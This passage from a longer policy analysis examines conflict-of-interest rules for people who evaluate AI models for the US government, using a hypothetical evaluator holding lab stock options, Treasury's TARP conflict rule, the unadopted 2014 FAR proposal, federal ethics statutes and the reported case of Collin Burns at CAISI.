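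If the department later buys models based on these benchmarks, the people who wrote the benchmarks will have shaped its evaluation criteria. ExecutiveGov's account of the notice lists detailed technical requirements, such as resistance to gaming and clear scoring rules, but no condition on the benchmark writers' finances. Hansen's account of the NIST hosting notice doesn't mention such a condition either. Notices often leave out standard clauses, so a final agreement could still include one on finances.

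Grants and cooperative agreements, like joint research agreements, fall outside the FAR because the government uses them to support work, not to buy it. A university researcher who studies model failures on a federal grant must follow the university's conflict-of-interest policy and any conditions the funder sets.

### An evaluator with $800,000 in options

This hypothetical case assumes that the clause applies. Judith trained models for four years at Lab A, a private company, and then joined a testing firm with 12 employees. An agency has hired the firm to help it choose an AI assistant from Lab A, Lab B or Lab C. The winner will receive a $40 million contract.

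Judith holds vested options to buy 4,000 Lab A shares at a strike price of $20 each. Investors last valued the shares at $220 each. Her paper gain is therefore $200 a share, or $800,000, and a 1 percent change in the share price would change that gain by $8,800.

#### Disclosure

The firm must obtain Judith's disclosure when it assigns her to the task. Her options clearly belong in it, because the choice of vendor might affect them. The FAR does not require her to state their value. If the firm follows the drafters' suggestion and gives her a list of affected companies, she might just tick "Lab A". The firm would then know that she had an interest but not whether it was worth $800 or $800,000. It would need to ask for the number of options, the strike price, the latest share price and any limits on selling.

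Judith may not know the latest price, because private companies don't have to publish one. If investors have since paid $350 a share, her gain is $1.32 million.

Judith's disclosure may also miss some conflicts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation clause, any "relationship" that could impair her impartiality is a personal conflict of interest, but the required disclosure covers only employment and financial relationships, the finances of her family and household, and gifts. If her closest friend led the team that built Lab A's model, the firm could treat the friendship as a conflict if it knew, but the screening procedure does not require it to ask.

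#### The de minimis test

Her $800,000 in options seems clearly too much to count as de minimis, since it equals four years' pay at $200,000 a year. But the firm could argue that it should measure how much the contract affects the value of her options, not their total value.

Suppose Lab A has a billion shares and is worth $220 billion. If the agency's contract would bring the lab profits worth $20 million, it adds 2 cents to each share and $80 to Judith's options, an amount few people would risk their careers for. A contract would have to add $2.2 billion to the lab's value to move the share price by 1 percent.

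This argument is stronger than it looks, but it leaves out some ways the task could affect the share price. Other agencies might follow the first one's choice. If the tests showed that Lab A's model leaked taxpayers' records and the news got out, a 5 percent fall in the price would cost Judith $44,000. She may also never do this calculation. Someone with most of her savings in a company may simply want it to do well, and that could influence her work even when the money at stake in one contract is trivial.

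The wording also favors caution. An interest is a conflict if it "could impair" Judith's impartiality, while the exclusion covers only a de minimis interest that "would not" impair it. If the firm is unsure, the interest seems to be a conflict that the exclusion does not cover. "Interest" most naturally means what she holds, so the firm would struggle to call her options de minimis, though it could use the $80 figure to argue that they could not impair her work. The dollar thresholds for federal employees do not apply to her.

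If she had 40 options, with a paper gain of $8,000, the firm could much more easily decide that they were de minimis.

#### Selling

If Judith could sell everything before the work began, the conflict would largely disappear. But options usually cannot be transferred, so she would first have to use them to buy the shares for $80,000. She might also owe tax on the $800,000 gain, which would be $280,000 at a combined rate of 35 percent. She might therefore need $360,000 to get shares that Lab A could stop her from selling. Federal officials who have to sell can sometimes postpone the tax, but a contractor's employee cannot.

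Buying the shares without selling them would make her conflict worse. An unused option can at worst become worthless, but if she held the shares, she could lose up to $80,000 of her own money.

The date of a sale matters too. Suppose Judith joins the project, learns that Lab A's model has failed, and sells her shares in a tender offer the following week. She no longer has a stake, but she may have used nonpublic information for personal gain, which the clause forbids. She should sell before she sees any results, but Lab A controls when the next tender offer takes place.

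Under Subpart 3.11, the firm can only keep her off the task; it cannot make her sell her equity. One commenter on the 2009 draft worried that the rule could force divestitures and that small businesses would suffer most. The drafters acknowledged that a company with few employees may struggle to replace an employee who has a conflict, but they did not exempt small firms.

#### Recusal

Testing only Lab B and Lab C would not remove Judith's conflict, because a low score for either rival helps Lab A. She could also change the result without marking any answers. Suppose colleagues have already scored two models on coding and on summarizing documents, and Judith helps to choose how much each skill counts:

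| | Coding score | Document score | Total if coding counts for 40% | Total if coding counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 70 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Lab B | 75 | 84 | 80.4 | 79.5 |

Lab B wins if coding counts for 40 percent, and Lab A wins if it counts for 50 percent. Either weight could be sensible for a general-purpose assistant. Judith might honestly believe that coding matters more, partly because she spent four years at a lab that was good at it. Her one holding therefore disqualifies her from the whole comparison.

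The clause bars a conflicted employee from a "task" but does not define the word. A firm could call the scoring of Lab B's answers a separate task, and the text does not expressly forbid this. The better reading is that the task includes everything that affects the choice, because the disclosure must cover interests that the task "might" affect. Partial recusal makes more sense when the models do not compete directly. If an agency will admit every model that meets a fixed safety standard to a shared platform, failing Lab B does not by itself give Lab A a place, although Lab A would have one fewer competitor on the platform.

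Full recusal also means Judith gives no informal help. If a colleague asks her over lunch which questions Lab A's models usually get wrong, her answer is advice on evaluating proposals.

#### Mitigation and waiver

If the firm cannot satisfactorily prevent the conflict and still wants Judith, it has to ask the agency for an exception. The 2011 Federal Acquisition Regulation notice estimated that preparing a mitigation request would take about eight hours. The firm might propose that colleagues choose the questions and weights before she joins, that she grade answers without knowing which model wrote them, and that a second person grade a sample. Hiding the names might not work, because Judith helped train Lab A's models and may recognize how they write.

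The firm would also have to show exceptional circumstances. It could point to her rare knowledge of how models fail, but the agency might reply that another evaluator could do the job adequately. Subpart 3.11 has no standard for how much better a conflicted expert must be than her replacement.

Applying is risky because the clause requires the firm to remove Judith from the contract if the agency approves a plan and she will not accept its conditions. If the firm had reassigned her at the start without applying, she would have lost only the comparison and could have worked on other parts of the contract. For a small firm with one agency customer, this may be a good reason not to apply.

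### Changing the facts

#### Unvested equity

People who leave a lab usually lose their unvested equity, so a covered employee who holds unvested equity probably still has a tie to the lab. Suppose Judith had no options but advised Lab A part-time in return for 1,000 shares, worth $220,000, which would vest over the next two years. Subpart 3.11 does not mention vesting, but it lists consulting relationships and advisory board memberships as sources of financial interests, so the firm can identify a conflict without deciding whether unvested shares are a present interest. These shares may put more pressure on her than vested ones, because Lab A could end the arrangement before they vest and keep them.

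Some equity falls between the two, such as a restricted stock unit that has met its time condition but still awaits a stock-market listing. The holder no longer needs to stay on good terms with the lab to keep it, but has a strong reason to want the listing to succeed, and a large federal contract would probably help.

#### A spouse's options

If Judith's husband held the 4,000 options, the result would be almost the same. The FAR's examples of financial interests also include wages and salaries, so his pay from Lab A would count even if he had no stock. Judith could not solve the problem by selling, since the options would be his, and he might refuse to sell for reasons unrelated to her work.

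The rule is less clear about which relatives and household members it covers. Commenters said that "close family members" and "other members of the household" were vague, but the drafters declined to define them. A brother in another city who works for Lab A might be a close family member. A housemate who works there might be a member of the household, at least if he and Judith share expenses. Judith would have to ask the housemate about his stock to complete her disclosure, and he would have no obligation to tell her.

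#### A pending job offer

Suppose Lab B offers Judith a job halfway through the tests. If she negotiates, she has a second conflict and must update her disclosure. The second conflict would not cancel out the first, because she could still be unfair to Lab C, and the two interests are unlikely to be equally strong.

An unanswered message from a recruiter is harder to classify. The Subpart 3.11 definition covers "seeking or negotiating" for employment, and Judith does neither by receiving a message. For purchases above a certain value, federal officials must report contacts with a bidder about possible jobs, including unsolicited ones, and must reject the possibility or withdraw from the purchase. The Subpart 3.11 definition also doesn't specify when the conflict ends if Judith turns the offer down. An official who has withdrawn needs the agency's permission to return, but Judith's employer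 would decide her case.

#### Stock that she has pledged to charity

Judith might promise to give 80 percent of her Lab A equity to charity. Until she transfers it, she owns all of it. If the promise binds her legally, she arguably has a personal stake in only 800 options, but their paper gain of $160,000 is still a lot of money.

If she had already bought the shares and given them away irrevocably, a later rise in their price would not make her richer. But she might care a great deal about the charity, or advise it on how to spend the proceeds. Some people might try harder to protect a donation that could pay for malaria nets than money they would spend on a larger house. Subpart 3.11 lists "gifts" as a source of conflicts, but in context that means gifts to a covered employee, not gifts she makes. The firm would have to decide whether her connection to the charity was a "personal activity,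 or relationship" that could impair her work.

#### Equity in a rival

Suppose the agency has already bought Lab A's assistant and hires the firm for acceptance testing, but Judith's options are in Lab B. Although Lab B has no part in the contract, the agency may buy from it instead if she recommends rejecting the assistant. She therefore has an incentive to fail the assistant even if it is good, the opposite of the incentive that equity in Lab A would create.

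Subpart 3.11 does not mention rivals, but it requires disclosure of interests that the task "might" affect, which should include interests in rivals. The firm could easily miss Judith's options if its list named only the vendor whose model it was testing. A firm that tests frontier models should put the other frontier labs on every list, and probably the large technology companies that own stakes in them.

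The rule would cover many people, including some who have never worked at a lab. The exclusion for diversified mutual funds may not apply to an exchange-traded fund that invests only in AI companies, which the FAR does not address. An evaluator with $10,000 in such a fund would probably rely on the de minimis exclusion instead.

### Measurement and judgment

Judith's firm could argue, more ambitiously, that equity need not bias a technical measurement. If a computer gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and counts the correct answers, the result does not depend on who started the program.

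For a test like this, the argument is largely right. Judith could change the score only by tampering with the program or misreporting the result, and a colleague could check by rerunning the test. Subpart 3.11 does not separate measurement from judgment, but a personal conflict exists only if the interest could impair her ability to act impartially when performing under the contract. Other people have fixed the program's questions, settings and scoring, so a firm could reasonably conclude that starting it leaves her almost no room to be partial.

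Most evaluations depend on many choices by the evaluator, who selects the questions, the instructions to the model, the time limit and the tools it may use. These choices can affect scores more than the differences between models do. If a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a task on one attempt, it has about a 94 percent chance of solving it at least once in three, assuming the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows one attempt and another who allows three could therefore report very different results for the same model, both accurately. After the test, the evaluator also decides whether to count refusals as failures and whether to drop questions that seem to have errors.

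Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, depends even more on who does it. Suppose a determined tester would find a way around the model's safeguards after 12 hours. If Judith stops after eight and reports that she found no way around them, her report is true. Nobody can show that she stopped early because of her stock options, and she may not know it herself.

A conflict is easier to manage in some parts of the work than in others:

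| Work | What an evaluator with equity could influence | How a colleague could check |
|---|---|---|
| Running fixed questions with automatic scoring | Very little without falsifying results | Rerun the test |
| Setting time limits, tools and number of attempts | How high each model scores | Apply several settings to every model |
| Grading written answers | Borderline grades | Have a second person grade them without the models' names |
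| Red-teaming | How long and how inventively she searches | Repeat the search with someone else |
| Deciding which failures matter | The final recommendation | Reach a separate conclusion from the full results |

A mitigation plan could use these differences to confine Judith to running fixed tests. But she would still learn confidential results that bear on the value of her options, and Lab B could reasonably complain if it lost narrowly and then learned of her stake. The firm must tell its staff to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, whether or not the measurement was sound.

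The plan would also waste most of her expertise, because an agency does not need a former frontier-lab researcher to start a program. She is valuable because she knows what to test, notices when a result looks wrong and pursues weaknesses that others would miss, and those are the parts of the job that her equity could influence.

Agencies can reduce the amount of judgment in each test, as the Mystic Depot notice partly tried to do by calling for reproducible tests, clear scoring criteria and baselines drawn from open models. But the people writing its benchmarks would still have to decide which capabilities a mission needs and how to break them into measurable tasks. Every later run would repeat those choices, however impartial the person running it. An agency that relies on standard benchmarks should therefore look most closely at the finances of the people who write them. Many of those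 people work under research agreements or commercial contracts, where clause 52.203-16 is usually absent.

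## Two wider rules for contractor staff: the bank rescue and the 2014 proposal

Subpart 3.11 covers only acquisition support, but the government has twice tried to regulate the private finances of contractor staff who do other work. In 2009 the Treasury Department wrote a strict rule for one program, the bank rescue that followed the financial crisis, and enforced it for years. In 2014 the agencies that issue the FAR proposed extending clause 52.203-16 to many more kinds of work across the government, but the proposal never became part of the FAR.

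### Why the rescue needed people from the industry

Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 3 October 2008. It let Treasury commit up to $700 billion to buy assets that banks could not sell, many of them mortgages or mortgage-backed securities, and to support the financial system in other ways. Congress cut the limit to $475 billion in 2010.

Treasury needed people who could value these assets and manage its investments, but it had few of its own. It had no trading desk and little experience of capital markets, according to *Examining Treasury's Use of Financial Crisis Contracting Authority* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the program. Treasury also told the panel that it sometimes needed an independent opinion of an asset's value, and that hiring its own staff would have taken too long for a program it expected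 to close quickly.

Treasury therefore hired private firms. By the end of September 2010 it had 96 contracts and agreements worth $436.7 million. Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that the government had rescued in 2008, had 600 employees working on the program, and Treasury had 220. People who could price mortgage securities had usually learned how at firms that owned, sold or managed them. Similarly, many of the people who know how frontier models fail have worked at a frontier lab.

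Some of the firms had ordinary contracts under the FAR. Others had financial agency agreements, which date from the 1860s and let a company act on Treasury's behalf and do inherently governmental work that contractors may not do. The conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees did not apply to either group's staff, and Subpart 3.11 did not yet exist. The rescue law authorized Treasury to write its own rules "to address and manage or to prohibit" conflicts.

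Treasury issued guidelines three days after the law passed. Its interim rule, *TARP Conflicts of Interest* (2009), took effect on 21 January 2009 without prior public comment because the department considered the matter urgent. The final rule, *TARP Conflicts of Interest* (2011), took effect on 2 November 2011, the day the FAR councils published Subpart 3.11.

### What Treasury required

The rescue rule applied to every "key individual", meaning anyone who took part personally and substantially in negotiating, performing or monitoring the firm's work for Treasury, and it had no list of covered tasks. Giving advice counted, even if only to colleagues. Subcontractors and consultants had the same duties as the main firm. Treasury exempted administrative services, such as parking and legal databases, but the rule had no general exemption for commercial services like the one that limits clause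 52.203-16. The interim rule had also covered managers who worked on the arrangement, but Treasury dropped those without a substantive role after firms objected.

Before starting work, each key individual had to tell her employer in writing about any personal, business or financial relationship, including those of her spouse and dependent children, that would make a reasonable person question her objectivity. The FAR councils later rejected this reasonable-person test for contractor staff. But Treasury's definition of family was narrower than the FAR's. The interim rule had included any relative with whom the employee had a "close personal relationship", but Treasury agreed with commenters that this was too subjective and dropped that category.

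People who bought, valued, managed or sold troubled assets had to disclose more, at least as much as Form 450 requires. Many federal employees file that form as a confidential financial report. Treasury had first chosen Form 278, the longer report for senior officials, but commenters complained that it was slow to complete and intrusive, and GAO recommended Form 450.

The firm kept the disclosures, as employers do under Subpart 3.11, but it also had to certify to Treasury that no key individual had a personal conflict, or that Treasury had approved a mitigation plan or waiver for anyone who did. The certificate was due within ten business days of the start of an arrangement, and the firm had to renew it at least once a year. If the firm learned of a new conflict, it had five business days to tell Treasury and describe its response. A firm that lied could be prosecuted for making a false statement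 to the government.

A person with a conflict could not work on the program unless the firm neutralized the conflict to the satisfaction of the TARP chief compliance officer, a Treasury official. The officer could also waive a requirement when a waiver was clearly in the government's interest. This standard was easier to meet than the FAR's "exceptional circumstances", and the decision did not have to go to the head of a contracting activity. Treasury still expected to need waivers only rarely, for conflicts that no plan could adequately mitigate.

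Treasury also restricted trading. Someone who helped it value or sell specific assets could not buy them from Treasury, or help anyone else buy them, while the arrangement lasted. Someone who advised on a program to purchase assets could not sell to that program. The rule did not require employees to sell what they already owned. It mentioned divestiture only as one way for a firm to address its organizational conflicts.

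Some firms added safeguards. BNY Mellon, a bank that worked for the program, told the Congressional Oversight Panel that it physically separated its TARP staff from colleagues who managed other clients' assets. It also kept a list of restricted securities, collected quarterly disclosures from employees and limited their personal trading. The panel doubted that every firm did as much.

The firms that might have to comply wrote most of the comments on the interim rule. Two sections of the American Bar Association called the rule cumbersome and its deadlines unrealistic. AllianceBernstein, which managed investments for the program, objected to the cost. Another commenter wanted firms to report organizational conflicts only above some threshold of importance. The Treasury Department refused because it wanted to hear about every possible conflict and judge for itself which ones mattered. It also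 said a threshold "could invite abuse". Under Subpart 3.11, the employer makes the comparable judgment about its staff by deciding whether a holding is de minimis.

Consider Judith, the hypothetical evaluator with $800,000 in Lab A options. Under a rule like Treasury's, her firm could not have decided on its own that a mitigation plan was good enough, and it would have had to sign a certificate. But if the firm had concluded, in good faith or out of self-interest, that her options posed no conflict, it would have certified that she had none, and the agency might never have learned what they were worth.

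### What the audits found

Treasury had trouble applying the rule at first. In December 2008 GAO called for final conflict regulations and a system for monitoring whether firms carried out their mitigation plans. A few months later, GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* found that Treasury had not finished reviewing the firms' existing plans and needed to better document its decisions on conflicts.

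In October 2010 the Congressional Oversight Panel thought that Treasury took conflicts seriously and noted that some experts had praised its contracting. The Panel mainly criticized the process for relying on firms to report their own conflicts, which gave the public "only limited assurance" that Treasury knew about all of them. It recommended an independent way to check.

Treasury began visiting firms in 2011, either for a short design review of their written procedures or for a longer compliance review of whether they followed them. By the end of March 2012 it had done 11 of each. For comparison, by June 2012 it had awarded or used 128 contracts and purchase agreements and signed 19 financial agency agreements.

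GAO's *Treasury Continues to Implement Its Oversight System for Addressing TARP Conflicts* (2012) reports that on these visits Treasury found reasonable controls at most of the financial agents it reviewed, along with some errors to be expected from a self-certification system. One firm had certified that its key individuals had no personal conflicts before it received their financial disclosures. Some employees filed their reports of holdings late or with mistakes, and some firms were slow to review brokerage statements. One firm had no process to ensure that its mitigation plans were fully carried out. At another, Treasury found significant weaknesses in controls and management, and the relationship later ended.

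None of these problems would necessarily have shown up in the certificates. The firm that certified too early may have had no conflicted staff, but it had no basis for saying so when it signed.

GAO also counted 1,574 questions that firms and others sent to Treasury's compliance staff between 2009 and March 2012. Treasury usually answered within days. Of these questions, 1,009 concerned a possible conflict, and Treasury denied 27, or fewer than 3 percent. It is hard to tell from this whether Treasury was lenient, because the category mixed personal conflicts with organizational ones and requests to approve vendors, and firms may have asked mainly about cases they expected to win. Treasury denied none of the 39 waiver requests, but most were administrative, including several to use Form 450 before the final rule allowed it. The waiver figures are therefore weak evidence of how Treasury treated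 an expert with a large stake in a bank.

GAO did not examine whether any particular firm or employee had a conflict. Its audit is good evidence that an agency can run such a system and catch careless paperwork, but it does not show whether the system made anyone's valuations more honest.

The rule also did not clearly cover everyone who handled rescue money. In the Public-Private Investment Program, Treasury invested alongside private managers who bought mortgage securities. The conflict rule applied to contracts and agreements for services, but the Congressional Oversight Panel classed these deals as investments. POGO, a watchdog group, reports in *GAO Gives Treasury Its One Year TARP Checkup* that the program's special inspector general criticized Treasury for refusing to take basic steps against the managers' conflicts. Subpart 3.11 has a similar gap, since it does not cover researchers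 who work with CAISI under joint research agreements.

The Treasury Department's rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. It applies only to TARP, so no agency can use it for AI evaluation without new authority or contract terms of its own.

### The 2014 proposal

The law behind Subpart 3.11 also required the White House's procurement office to consider whether contractor staff doing other work needed similar rules. In November 2011 the government asked for public comment and got one response. The respondent thought it was too early to extend a rule that had only just begun to appear in contracts.

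Congress raised the question again in section 829 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, which told the Secretary of Defense to review whether a wider rule would serve the department and taxpayers. In February 2013 the department asked its components for their views, and 23 military departments and defense agencies replied. Most thought protections for additional functions would help. The department concluded that a wider rule "may be in the best interest" of itself and taxpayers, and the FAR's signatories agreed to open a case that August.

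The result was FAR Case 2013-022, which DoD, GSA, and NASA published on 2 April 2014 as *Extension of Limitations on Contractor Employee Personal Conflicts of Interest* (2014). It would have expanded the definition of a covered employee to include anyone performing a function "closely associated with inherently governmental functions", whether or not that function involved purchasing. It would also have added people working under personal services contracts, in which an agency supervises a contractor's staff much as it does its own employees. Agencies may use such contracts only where a law allows it, as with some legal or medical work.

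Section 829 also mentioned staff augmentation, in which a contractor supplies people to work alongside an agency's staff, but the proposal did not make it a separate category. These workers would have been covered only if their tasks were on the list or they had personal services contracts.

For the list of functions, the agencies pointed to section 7.503(d) of the FAR. It gives 19 examples, six of which concern planning, awarding or managing contracts, much like the acquisition support that Subpart 3.11 already covers. The other 13 are, in short:

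- budget preparation, including efficiency studies and cost analyses;
- reorganization and planning;
- analyses, feasibility studies and options for officials who are developing policy;
- developing regulations;
- helping to answer Freedom of Information Act requests;
- work that gives access to confidential business information or other sensitive information, except where the security program for classified contracts applies;
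- explaining agency policy, for example at conferences or in training courses;
- situations in which people might take the contractor's staff for agency employees;
- arbitration and other dispute resolution;
- constructing buildings meant to be secure against foreign eavesdropping;
- inspection;
- legal advice to officials;
- some security work, such as transporting prisoners.

The main differences between the three rules are these:

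| | Subpart 3.11 | Rescue rule (2011) | 2014 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Acquisition support | Any substantive work for TARP | All functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones, and personal services |
| Who reads the disclosures | The employer | The employer | The employer |
| What the agency normally receives | Reports of violations and requests for exceptions | A certificate at least yearly, and notice of each new conflict | Same as Subpart 3.11 |
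| Who approves mitigation | Head of the contracting activity | TARP chief compliance officer | Head of the contracting activity |
| Commercial services | Exempt | Covered, unless administrative | Exempt |

#### Would it have covered AI testing?

A contractor's employee who tests an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities would probably have been a covered employee under the 2014 proposal, even if the government had no plans to buy the model. The entry on confidential business information fits her work best, because a lab that gives her early access to a model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, is showing her something its competitors would pay to see. The entry on policy analysis would also fit if officials used her results to decide what to do about a risk. Inspection is a weaker match, because it usually means checking a product against a requirement, and labs submit their models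 to CAISI voluntarily.

The list would also have covered some people who never evaluate a model. For example, a technician at a company that hosts open-weight models for CAISI learns little about the models that isn't already public, but he might see confidential test questions. If he did, he would have had to disclose his shares in a competing lab.

The proposal would still have left gaps. It kept the exemptions for commercial services and for contracts below the simplified acquisition threshold, and it did not cover joint research agreements, grants, or evaluations that the labs paid for. A classified test might have fallen outside the entry on confidential information, but the entry on policy analysis might still have covered it.

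The employer would also still have judged its own staff's disclosures. Treasury's rule covered one program and gave the agency a say over every conflict a firm identified. The 2014 proposal would have covered far more people but given the agency little new information.

#### The cost and the outcome

The wider rule would have covered many contracts. In the year to 1 March 2013, agencies recorded 22,716 contract actions above the threshold for functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones, some of which Subpart 3.11 already covered. They recorded another 5,369 for personal services. Small businesses received 13,332 of these actions, which DoD, GSA, and NASA estimated went to about 4,444 separate firms.

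Under the 2014 proposal, annual recordkeeping would take an estimated 59 hours for each of 9,361 contractors, or 552,299 hours in all. That is about nine times the 2009 proposal's estimate for reviewing records, though the two estimates may not count the same tasks.

The public had until 2 June 2014 to comment. The change never entered the FAR, and both the current clause and the overhaul's model text still cover only acquisition support. Section 829 required only a review, so no statute prevented the government from dropping the proposal.

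### How wide should a rule be?

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in government procedure, had proposed a more selective approach in June 2011. In Recommendation 2011-3, it asked the FAR Council to write model contract language on personal conflicts and the misuse of nonpublic information, for contracts with a high risk of either. It aimed to protect the riskiest work without burdening every contractor.

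The argument for extending the rules beyond acquisition support is that contractor employees can also influence decisions that are not purchases. If an evaluator's report persuades officials that a model is safe to release, her shares in the lab matter at least as much as they would in a $40 million competition. A federal employee with the same shares would generally have to stay out of that work or get an exemption. Contractor staff who learn a lab's secrets can also profit by trading on them, even if they influence no decision.

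The arguments against mainly concern burden and breadth. The 2014 list covers both a lawyer who advises officials and a builder who works on a secure room, though the builder's investments rarely matter. Asking thousands of people about holdings unrelated to their work may lead firms to treat disclosure as a formality. Commenters' privacy complaints about the original rule would apply to many more employees. For a small firm, 59 hours a year may make some government work not worth bidding for.

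These objections are much weaker against a narrow rule for AI evaluation. Treasury's staff handled about 40 inquiries a month when the program had fewer than 100 contracts and agreements. They could not have done the same for 28,000 contract actions a year, but far fewer firms test frontier models for the government. An agency such as CAISI could put similar terms in its testing contracts, including a certificate from the firm, a named official to approve mitigation, and occasional visits to compare employees' disclosures with their brokerage statements. Brokerage statements would often miss options in a private lab, so the official would also need to see the grant documents.

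## Officials with AI holdings: Burns, Hogarth and Sacks

If Judith, the hypothetical evaluator with $800,000 in Lab A options, worked for CAISI itself, she would face much stricter rules. The criminal statute on federal employees' financial interests, 18 U.S.C. 208, would apply to her, and government officials, not a contractor, would judge whether her options were a conflict.

Three people who took senior AI posts in government handled their stakes in AI companies differently. Collin Burns reportedly gave up his Anthropic stock, Ian Hogarth sold most of his AI holdings at a price fixed in advance, and David Sacks sold some of his and obtained waivers for the rest. Hogarth served in Britain, where the American statute does not apply.

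### The criminal statute

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it an offense for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. The statute also treats some other parties' interests as hers, including those of her spouse, minor children and any company with which she is negotiating a job.

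The statute covers special government employees, whom agencies appoint to temporary duties for up to 130 days a year, with or without pay. It does not name contractors' staff, so it would apply to Judith only if she joined the government.

A "particular matter" must focus on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualifies, but a change to safety rules for all employers does not. By the same reasoning, a contract for a chatbot and a regulation that applies only to frontier labs would both qualify.

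The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's interest, but the dollar amount is "immaterial". Judith's firm might argue that one contract would add only $80 to the value of her options, but a federal employee could not rely on that argument and would need an exemption or a waiver.

A federal evaluator who tests one lab's unreleased model is probably working on a particular matter, because the test focuses on that lab. It is less clear that the test would affect her shares, since labs submit models voluntarily and the results may stay confidential. But if a bad result could delay the model's release, the effect seems real enough to keep her off the test. Subpart 3.11 would probably not cover a contractor's employee doing the same test.

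A former job is not in itself a financial interest. The regulation gives the example of an Environmental Protection Agency engineer who will receive a $500 monthly pension from a waste company he used to work for. He may check the company's compliance without breaking the criminal statute, because his work will not affect its ability to pay him. A separate ethics rule still requires him to consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

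### The dollar exemptions

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees these rules, can exempt interests that are too remote or too small to matter. The federal regulations set dollar limits, whereas the contractor rule leaves its de minimis level undefined. In a matter involving specific companies, such as a contract competition, an employee may take part while holding up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the companies affected, including shares held by her spouse and minor children.

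The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018) gives the example of an Agriculture Department employee who owns $25,000 of stock in a listed company and has to evaluate its bid to renovate his offices. He can sell $10,000 of the stock, keep the rest and evaluate the bid.

To count as "publicly traded" under the $15,000 exemption, a stock must be registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange, so shares in an unlisted lab do not qualify at any value. A federal employee with just the 40 options that Judith's firm could have treated as de minimis could not use the exemption. Options in a listed lab may not qualify either, because the regulation's definition of a security lists common and preferred stock but not options.

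Anthropic's shares could qualify for the exemption after the company's November 2026 listing, but the $15,000 limit makes it of little use to an early employee with a large grant.

The rules for funds are looser. A federal employee may work on matters that affect companies in a diversified mutual fund she owns. If the fund concentrates on the affected industry, she may still do so as long as she holds no more than $50,000 in such funds. An official with $10,000 in a fund of AI companies could therefore work on matters affecting those companies, while a contractor's employee with the same holding would depend on her firm's opinion.

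### Individual waivers

An employee whose holding is too large or of the wrong kind can ask for a waiver from the official who appointed her. She must first describe the matter and fully disclose her interest. Before she starts work, the official must find in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of her services. Presidents have delegated this power to agency heads and, for many White House staff, to the president's counsel.

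The main federal test concerns the size of the interest, so on its face an official cannot waive a large conflict merely because nobody else could do the job. By contrast, a shortage of experts is a good argument under the FAR's "exceptional circumstances" test for contractor staff. Members of federal advisory committees have a separate waiver, which depends partly on the need for their services.

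On request, an agency must give the public a copy of any federal waiver it grants, although it may withhold some confidential details. This requirement does not apply to FAR exceptions.

### Postponing the tax on a forced sale

An official who sells an investment to comply with conflict rules can sometimes postpone the capital gains tax under 26 U.S.C. 1043. She must get a certificate of divestiture from the director of OGE before she sells. Her agency's ethics official forwards her request with an opinion on why the sale is reasonably necessary. After the sale she has 60 days to put the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds, and the tax generally comes due when she sells those.

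Suppose she bought shares for $80,000 and they are now worth $880,000. At a 20 percent capital gains rate, she would postpone $160,000 of tax.

Neither contractor staff nor special government employees can get a certificate. The regulation limits eligibility to other officers and employees of the executive branch, their spouses and dependent children, and trustees who hold property for them.

Even for a regular federal employee, the certificate may be less useful for lab equity than for other investments, because it covers only capital gains and tax law treats much of what employees earn in stock as ordinary income. In the regulation's example, a Commerce Department employee who used options from an employee benefit plan to buy stock cannot have a certificate, because the gain on the sale would be ordinary income. Judith probably couldn't have one either if she joined the department, used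 her options and sold the shares on the same day. A colleague who had owned shares for years could postpone tax on their growth since she received them, provided she could find a buyer.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. Accounts differ on whether he started the job. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still onboarding. A note under the article acknowledged that an earlier version had described Burns as leaving CAISI.

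The Washington Post reported that Burns had started the job. According to Slashdot's summary of the Post's article, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he began on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Most later coverage agrees. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that he left less than a week after taking office, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also reports four days. These reports may rely on the Post, so they add little independent support. The two accounts could both be partly right, since a new employee may still be completing paperwork in his first week.

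The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, and praised Fall's scientific leadership. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about Burns's work for Anthropic, and one added that some senior White House figures had not known of his selection in advance. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

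None of these accounts gives a financial conflict as the reason. In a post that Slashdot quoted, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote that Burns had relocated for the job and parted with valuable Anthropic stock. Ball called the decision to remove Burns "a dumb but predictable own goal".

The reports do not state how many shares Burns gave up, what they were worth, or whether he sold them, surrendered them or lost unvested stock by resigning. The difference could be large, because only a sale would have brought him money. Anthropic listed its shares seven months later, and he would not have benefited from the listing on any stock he had given up.

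The dispute about Burns's start date could matter for his taxes. If he sold shares before he became a federal employee, he could not have obtained a certificate of divestiture, because OGE cannot issue one for property already sold. The regulation gives the example of a nominee who loses the certificate's tax relief by selling right after her Senate hearing, before she takes office. If Burns sold after he started, he would have needed a certificate before the sale to get that relief, and he had at most four days to obtain one.

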